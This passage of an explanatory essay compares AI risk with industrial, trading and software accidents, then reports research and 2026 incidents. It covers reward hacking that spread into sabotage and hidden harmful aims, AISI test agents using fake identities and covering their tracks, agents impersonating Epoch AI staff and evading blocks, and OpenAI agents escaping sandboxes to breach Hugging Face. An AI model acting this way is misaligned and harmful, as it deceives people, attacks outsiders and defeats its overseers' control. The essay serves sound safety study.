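Perrow also explains why catastrophes are rare. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He blames large, avoidable mistakes, so it was not what he calls a normal accident. Hundreds of plants could have done similar damage over the decades, but only one did. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential. To kill that many people, the gas also has to blow toward people who live nearby and have had no warning. The rarity of such disasters gives the optimists some support, but the people living near those American plants were safe because of luck.

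### Organisations with few accidents

In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that did hazardous work with few accidents. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy had fewer aircraft by then, but the fleet had shrunk far less than the losses. The researchers concluded that these "high-reliability organisations" can avoid serious accidents if they put safety first, train constantly, pay attention to small problems and let experienced front-line staff make decisions in a crisis.

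The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, and found that Perrow's explained them better. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) replies that the same near misses could show either that the country was lucky or that its safeguards worked.

They also point out that Perrow's categories don't match accident rates well. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated far less prone to such accidents, has always been dangerous. Perrow himself admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they failed.

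But Leveson and colleagues think the high-reliability researchers misread their examples too. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. If this is right, coupling is partly a design choice, for AI as much as for aircraft. However, loosely coupled systems are often less efficient.

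*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how an organisation can be highly reliable for a long time and still have a normal accident later, which would reconcile the two theories. A good safety record makes people complacent, and their everyday practice slowly drifts from the written procedures. This may cause no trouble for years, until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together and they find that they no longer can.

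### Early applications to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. People can't easily follow what many AI systems are doing, and errors can spread through networked systems faster than anyone can stop them. Monitors and automatic safeguards add parts that can also fail. Maas also doubted that there would be many warnings, because operators may not recognize a near miss.

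He allowed for exceptions. When a court uses an algorithm to advise on sentences, officials act slowly enough that they may catch errors. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and a reason to share lessons. Neither exception applies in war, where speed is an advantage and rivals keep their failures secret. He recommended, among other things, looser coupling and a variety of AI designs, so that one flaw would not bring down every system.

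Arnold and Toner (2021) divided AI failures into three types in *AI Accidents*. A system may malfunction when it receives unfamiliar inputs, pursue something subtly different from what its designers wanted, or operate in a way that people cannot adequately monitor or control. They expected severe accidents to be more likely under competitive pressure, or when systems are complex, too fast for people to interrupt, used by distracted or untrained people, or deployed as many copies of one model. In one of their invented scenarios, an engineer accidentally puts a few seconds of simulated data into a public feed. A power company's AI mistakes this for a huge oversupply of electricity and shuts down several plants, causing a regional blackout.

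Ordinary software has already had accidents of this kind, and their speed makes them very different from plane crashes.

### Airline safety

Commercial flying is the best example of people learning from failure. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The risk fell 39-fold, roughly halving each decade. Barnett (2019) put the risk of death per flight on US airlines at 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 and 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15. That is a 95% drop, more than the 80% cut the US regulator had aimed for.

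Even so, a couple of crashes can account for most of a year's airline deaths. The airline association IATA (2026) counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from 244 in 2024, and two crashes accounted for over three quarters of the 2025 deaths. Fatal accidents have still become rarer over the longer term, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

A plane crash usually harms one aircraft and the people near it, without spreading to other planes. Investigators have months or years to find the cause, and *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, partly credits the lessons from each crash for making flying safer. Barnett also credits technology and training. But learning from crashes depends on institutions that investigate them. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019–23 as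 international rules require, and only 19% in Africa. Passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in the countries with the weakest safety records as in those with the strongest.

A flaw shared across the Boeing 737 MAX fleet led to two crashes that killed 346 people before regulators grounded the planes. Arnold and Toner blame the haste with which Boeing developed the aircraft to compete with Airbus. After the first crash, in October 2018, the US regulator estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The planes kept flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators had found the danger in time to prevent it, but they did not act strongly enough.

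### Failures at trading speed

On 6 May 2010 a US fund manager began selling $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to the two US market regulators' report that September, its computer program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price of the futures fell 3% in four minutes.

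An automatic mechanism at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and buyers came back. But panic selling had spread to individual shares, and some of them sold for a penny while the futures recovered. Most prices recovered within about 15 minutes. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Within weeks regulators introduced a five-minute trading halt for any large company's shares if their price moved too sharply, and they later replaced it with limits on how far prices could move. On 24 August 2015 the limits caused nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder for traders to price funds that held the affected shares. Explaining the 2010 crash took longer. In 2015 US prosecutors accused a trader working from his parents' house in London of contributing to it with fake orders. The regulators' report had not identified him, and economists still disagree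 about how much he mattered.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had no automatic pause to stop the trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that still switched on an old function on the eighth server. That function kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. As a result, Knight's system made over four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

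Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated them as alarms. Then, while trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them. They eventually shut the system down. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight needed a $400 million rescue. But most of its losses were other traders' gains, so society lost far less than Knight did.

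### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells security software to organisations around the world, sent its customers a faulty file. The file made the software look for a 21st value when there were only 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. The file had passed an automated test because the test also had a bug.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Many could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. About 97% of the affected systems were working again within six days, but airlines had cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals had postponed operations. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone, excluding Microsoft.

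This was a correlated failure. If each of the 8.5 million computers had instead crashed badly once every three years, at random, about 7,800 would have crashed on an average day, and their owners would hardly have noticed one another's problems. CrowdStrike's customers had about 1,100 times that many crashes at once, all needing the same kind of technician. It helped that more than 99% of the world's Windows computers were unaffected. CrowdStrike now sends such files to a small group of machines first.

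The five conditions held to very different degrees in these cases.

| Case | Harm bounded | Failures independent | Detected in time | Reversible | Correction kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crashes | Yes, usually to one aircraft | Mostly, but not for the 737 MAX | Often, before the next crash | Not for the victims | Yes, over decades |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Yes | No | For the futures, by an automatic pause; too late for some shares | Largely | Partly; the new halts caused trouble in 2015 |
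| Knight Capital, 2012 | For the market, but barely for the firm | Yes, one firm's fault | No | Hardly | Too late for Knight |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes, but at a cost of billions | No | Too late for 8.5 million machines | Yes, slowly and by hand | Yes, after the event |

The three software failures did their damage within minutes or hours, long before anyone fully understood the cause. This suggests that human supervisors may not catch fast AI failures as they happen. But society recovered from all three, partly because people and systems outside the failure were still working. Exchanges could cancel trades, investors could rescue a firm, and technicians could repair computers by hand. People would lose some of that protection if they relied on the same AI for both the work and the repairs.

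### Oil and democracy

Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, so they offer a partial test of the claim that rulers stop serving people they don't need. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a 0-to-10 scale of democracy five years later. He allowed for income, earlier levels of democracy and several other differences.

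Countries that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people press less for a say in government. They can also pay for stronger security forces. And oil wealth may not bring the education and the industrial and service jobs that help people organise.

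*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, a 2011 paper by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, challenged this finding. A country with a weak state may fail to develop other industries and also stay undemocratic, so oil could make up a large share of its economy without being the reason for its dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked individual countries over time, using records that went back as far as 1800. They also compared changes in resource-rich countries with those in similar countries that had few resources. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it went with more democracy.

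Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long record combined the periods before and after many governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, so oil did little to free rulers from relying on taxpayers. Reanalysing Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had held back democracy since the takeovers.

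The reply fits the theory well, since only money that reaches a government can make it less dependent on its people. But such explanations are easier to find after an unwelcome result than before one. On balance, the studies moderately support the claim that oil revenue under a government's control helps autocrats stay in power. They don't show that it destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

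Democracy is also only one part of how a state serves people. Qatar's rulers give citizens little say in government but provide them with free healthcare and many public jobs, an arrangement that resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population, do most of the work, and have fewer rights than citizens. The state badly needs their labour, but being needed gives workers influence only if they can withhold their work, and Qatar can replace any one of them and send troublemakers home.

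### How English kings lost power

Humanity could lose its influence the way the British monarchy did. The monarch kept a title, a palace and a large income but lost nearly all control over government, much of it gradually. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708 or dismissed a government since 1834. Ministers took over more of the decisions, and no single step looked like the end of royal power.

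But force played a large part in the earlier history. Rebel barons made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215. Parliament defeated Charles I in a civil war and had him executed in 1649. James II fled in 1688 after William of Orange landed with an army. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the settlement after 1688 lasted partly because Parliament could credibly threaten to remove another king who broke it. On this reading, later monarchs gave way peacefully because everyone knew that earlier kings had been forced to yield or removed.

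Dependence and force are hard to separate in the fall of Charles I. He ruled without Parliament for 11 years, until a war with Scotland left him too short of money to continue. His need for taxes gave his opponents an opportunity, and they later defeated him with an army. The example supports the idea that power moves towards whoever controls what a ruler needs. It is weaker evidence that power can shift completely without a threat of force, as the fully peaceful version of gradual disempowerment requires.

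### Where the analogies stop

None of the technologies in these cases chose its own actions. Knight's software, for example, did not try to stop anyone from switching it off. Perrow argues that catastrophes are rare because several conditions must coincide, but a system that chooses its actions could bring some of them about. If a disaster needs four independent conditions, each with a one in ten chance of being present, all four will coincide once in 10,000 times. If a system can bring about three of them itself, the chance rises to one in ten. A thousand near misses without a disaster would then be weak evidence of what such a system could do.

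The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, written by someone who worked on models of AI risk for the British government, applies methods from Leveson's book of the same name. It describes safety as a chain of oversight, from the engineers who monitor a system up to regulators and the public. An AI system could "act back" on every part of that chain, for example by falsifying the records that engineers rely on or by influencing the politicians who make the rules. The essay also predicts that AI will help people strengthen the chain, with better tools for detecting manipulation and tracing what AI systems have done.

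The examples of dependence have a different limit. Oil has no interests of its own, and English kings lost their power to other people. Both histories are about how people with power treat those they no longer need, so they apply most directly to a future in which a small group controls obedient AI. We can learn much less from them about AI systems that pursue their own goals.

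## Experiments on how AI systems fail

Knight Capital's trading software lost more than $460 million without pursuing any goal of its own. If AI systems fail like that, their mistakes will be scattered, and people can hope to catch or repair most of them. A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous, because it may work against the people trying to correct it. Researchers can look for these two kinds of failure by giving a model the same task many times and comparing its mistakes.

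### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued on his blog that the fear of a takeover depends on an unstated assumption that AI systems become more coherent as they become more intelligent. A system is more coherent when a single consistent set of goals explains more of what it does. Humans are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, he wrote, but they are a "hot mess" and keep changing their goals and sabotaging their own plans.

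Sohl-Dickstein persuaded 14 scientists to help him test whether more intelligent entities behave less coherently. Some of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. One group then ranked the whole list by intelligence and another ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and people may judge clever behaviour incoherent only because they don't understand it.

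He also noted that a less coherent system could still achieve more. If a system has a capability of 100 and applies half of it to its goal, it applies 50. A system with a capability of 1,000 that applies only a fifth is less coherent, but it applies 200.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. The team included Sohl-Dickstein, and most of its members worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They used a standard formula from statistics:

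Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the separate attempts differ from that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error incoherence = Variance / Error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a program has to pass four automatic tests, and two models each write it many times. Model A fails only the fourth test every time, while Model B fails one test, chosen at random, on each attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the average squared distance from a perfect score.

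| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the four tests | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 on each |
| Bias² | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error incoherence | 0% | 75% |

The models fail equally often, but only A fails systematically. B's incoherence stays below 100% because its average score still falls short of perfect.

Error incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error drops from 20 to 3, but error incoherence rises from 20% to 67%.

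For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the formula used the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers:

Average error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities on one attempt, and f̄ combines the attempts by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and converting the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the correct one 90% on half its attempts and 10% on the other half. Then f̄ gives it 50%, the first term is 0.69 and the second is 0.51, so error incoherence is 42%. Two other versions of the formula gave similar results.

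### Longer reasoning

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks were difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

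The clearest result was that errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models wrote more reasoning or took more actions. This held for all the tasks and leading models the researchers measured.

Some critics thought this was obvious, because harder tasks take longer and lead to more random mistakes. But in the coding measure, error incoherence would fall if harder tasks only made random failures more common. A model that fails each test at random 10% of the time has an error incoherence of 90%, and one that fails 50% of the time has an error incoherence of 50%.

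The researchers also split attempts at the same task into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. This largely rules out task difficulty as an explanation, but it doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the incoherence, because a model may also reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

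Telling models to reason for longer made them more accurate and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The change was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, averaging 16 answers cuts variance to 0.25 and error incoherence from 80% to 20%. A user can average answers to a quiz question but not bank transfers, because each transfer takes effect when the agent makes it. Scattered errors are therefore easier to tolerate when people can compare attempts before anything irreversible happens.

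### Larger models and the synthetic optimiser

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions. The larger models made fewer errors, and on easy questions their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size because variance fell more slowly than bias, but this trend was noisy.

They also built a small artificial test of whether a model learns the right goal faster than it learns to pursue it steadily. The task was to find the lowest point of a mathematical valley:

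f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The valley's lowest point is at b, and the matrix A sets its shape. The researchers made the valley long and narrow, curving 50 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its gentlest. They ran an ordinary program that moved downhill step by step from many starting points, and trained models of different sizes to predict its next step. Then they had each model descend without the program, using its own predictions.

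Small errors accumulated, and error incoherence rose with each step. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but they reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The result is encouraging, but every model was learning from a program with the correct goal, so it offers little evidence about what happens when training rewards the wrong goal.

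### The dispute over the study

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In their blog post, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

Critics soon argued online that the paper overstated its case. They pointed out that larger models were often no more incoherent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, while the abstract emphasised the cases where larger models were more incoherent. They also objected to the original term, "incoherence", because it suggests a confused mind. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would score as highly incoherent, even though it would almost never fail. A good poker player who bluffs at random would also vary from game to game without being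 confused.

The critics' most serious objection is that bias in these experiments came largely from a lack of ability, while the takeover argument concerns capable systems with the wrong goals. A small model that can't follow the valley isn't pursuing a different goal. A deceptive system could also pass every test while being measured, so researchers would learn little about its plans from its measured errors.

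The researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and they revised the paper and blog post to use the term "error incoherence". But they defended the main argument, saying that a scheming system would show up as bias because it would consistently produce a result its developers didn't want. They also said that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments do. The version for ICLR, a machine learning conference, describes the effect of size as ["task and experiment dependent"]. The result about length is much better supported than the forecast about superintelligence.

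The paper's conclusion has an important exception. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Better training shrinks the first gap but not the second. They believe the second gap was not meaningful in their tasks, but they worry that where it exists, it will cause most of the errors that more capable models make. That makes reward hacking more important, because reward hacking begins with a score that rewards the wrong thing.

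### Cheating that spread

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reward hacking affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways, though nobody had trained or told it to do so.

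When asked to help with a research project on detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When asked a simple question about its goals, it responded about half the time by reasoning about harmful aims and how to hide them behind a friendly answer. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on some tasks where it acted as an agent.

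When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The harm therefore seems to come less from the cheating itself than from what the model learns about how it is expected to behave.

The experiment shows one way that an ordinary training error can produce misbehaviour across many tasks. It doesn't establish how often this happens in practice, since the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked. The change of wording also succeeded, which gives developers an easy way to reduce the damage.

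### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) observed more elaborate misbehaviour in July 2026, during a test it had planned as routine. It asked agents based on seven models to find protected data on a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools.

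According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were responsible for all of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent real people messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code.

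AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, the sealed environments they ran in. But AISI thought that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people being careful.

The actions served the assigned task. In a number of runs, AISI had accidentally made the task harder with a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told.

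Anthropic later reviewed the incident and found that Mythos 5 was "very difficult to shift" from the attack once it had begun, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model persisted even when Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do this.

Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs. If those runs count as 1 and the rest as 0, the results have a bias² of about 0.04 and a variance of about 0.17. Their error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 79%, so by this measure the misbehaviour was mostly random. But in the worst run the agent kept to one plan, adapted when people resisted and covered its tracks. A model can be unpredictable about whether it breaks the rules and still be persistent once it does. Hägele and colleagues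 measured consistency between attempts, while the harm here depended more on consistency within a single attempt.

The runs were not fully independent either. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. An agent also left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and reused. The 19 actions were therefore not 19 separate decisions to break the rules, and treating the 10 runs as independent failures would make the rate look more certain than it is.

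Comparing models by such rates also requires care. Suppose a newer model completes an attack nobody asked for in 28% of simulated runs, compared with 7% for an older one. The newer model may be more willing to break the rules, or it may be no more willing but better at finishing what it starts, since the rate counts only completed attacks. Either would make it more dangerous, but better alignment training addresses only the willingness.

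### An impossible task

In October 2026 the AI safety company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to ten nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the instructions repeatedly told the agents never to give up or stop.

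On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's real website for administrator passwords and restricted records of test results. Epoch AI noticed the activity and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests, more than three a second, and 487 messages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. In some of the messages they posed as Epoch AI employees or as engineers who needed the information. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of agents at 80, possibly because it counts a different part of the test.)

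Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI about the experiment the next day, and they agreed to continue it on a copy of the website. Several agents looked for the real site anyway and reached it again, even after Trajectory Labs had tried to block them. The agents also set up a shared space for exchanging messages. In a final round with no internet connection, some agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to be blocking their access.

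Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October and says that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs said it had never asked for break-ins or impersonation. It admitted that it should have got Epoch AI's permission and should have added more safeguards. It suspended all its tests on 2 November.

The agents had been ordered never to stop, which makes their persistence less surprising. They resembled the robot in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, which takes an instruction to fetch paperclips quickly so literally that it steals them. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, a test revealed the fault. But its effects also reached an outside organisation that had not agreed to take part, and the agents continued after the researchers changed the set-up to stop them.

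Impossible tasks were also involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one by mistake. So models from three developers responded to apparently unsolvable tasks by looking for a way around the rules. The models seem to share this weakness, and training probably encourages it by rewarding a solution more than an honest report that none exists. A model can behave this way without a hidden ambition to gain power, and none of these tests found such an ambition.

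### What staged tests cannot show

Staged tests show what a model can do under pressure, but the rates they measure don't carry over to ordinary use. AISI's 21% for Mythos 5 comes from one difficult hacking task with open internet access and no filters, conditions that don't arise when someone uses a model to plan a holiday. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, but that it can't yet say how likely it would be.

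A test that finds no misbehaviour also has limits. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent and shared one underlying rate, that rate could be as high as about 7%. If an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a test of 122 runs has about a 1% chance of detecting it. Testers would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance, and a widely used model can exceed that number of runs in a short time.

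Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. A model that expects to be watched may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the test too reassuring. A model that thinks nothing is real may instead act less cautiously. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which models attacked real systems while apparently believing they were part of the test. Mythos 5 took a computer's 2026 date as a sign that the scene was staged.

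AISI doesn't know when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and its evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's review suggests that a mistaken belief was not the only cause, because Mythos 5 continued after being told that the developers were real, though it may not have believed this. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning, but this may leave out some of what influences its behaviour.

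Making tests safer could make this problem worse. Trajectory Labs now recommends disconnecting such experiments from the internet completely, which protects outsiders but may give a model more clues that its surroundings are artificial. AISI plans to keep some internet access so that its tests stay realistic, but it will tighten controls and monitor runs live.

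## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

The largest escape by AI agents in 2026 also began as a test. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies published accounts, and OpenAI let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist examine the agents' records. The accounts agree on most of what happened and differ mainly on what the agents were trying to achieve.

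### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI ran its test agents in sandboxes and meant to isolate most of these sandboxes from the internet and from one another. But many agents shared an internal service for downloading software. OpenAI says that on 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on this service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May some had also used the service to reach the internet.

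An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym but said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic that the service crashed. OpenAI revoked their credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board.

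Tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the security response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the agents still had the same reasons to misuse the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signs should have prompted a faster response.

### The break-in

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some of which could work for days.

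On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible, set up a new message board and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones, which make up 22% of the test.

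The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the public paper about ExploitGym, and they inferred that the grader would reject a flag unless they had found it through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so any of them could have submitted the flag and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist, and that effort led to the break-in.

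Hugging Face hosts data about many AI tests, so the agents looked there for clues. On 10 July one of them found users' credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked computers). About 700 agents ran commands on 41 servers and took credentials, four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

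Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process cut them off, but it can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. The company replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. When it told the public on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents were responsible.

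The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It learned of its part in the attack through a separate problem on 19 July, when agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of its research computers and unusual activity there set off an alert. OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

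By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Turning the models off took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but they later found another version running and stopped it on 29 July.

The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. Most of the burden fell on the people who cleaned up. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, says repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks, according to *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de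 sus agentes de IA autónomos* (Infobae, 2026).

### What the agents were after

Early accounts said the agents were looking for answers to copy. Fortune (2026) reports this and quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues, however, used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and concluded that about 60 of them mainly wanted to understand the grader. By the same classification, 97 of the 100 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure.

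An agent that is only trying to get an answer can stop once it has one. Many of these agents already had their flags but carried on for days because they were also trying to look honest, which made this an unusually destructive case of reward hacking.

The agents gathered access they had no immediate use for, and some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials for the group. This is some evidence for the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. But one of the most active coordinators lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no link between the company's systems and the test. This fits David Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and wanting enough to disempower everyone, and the records contain evidence of only the first.

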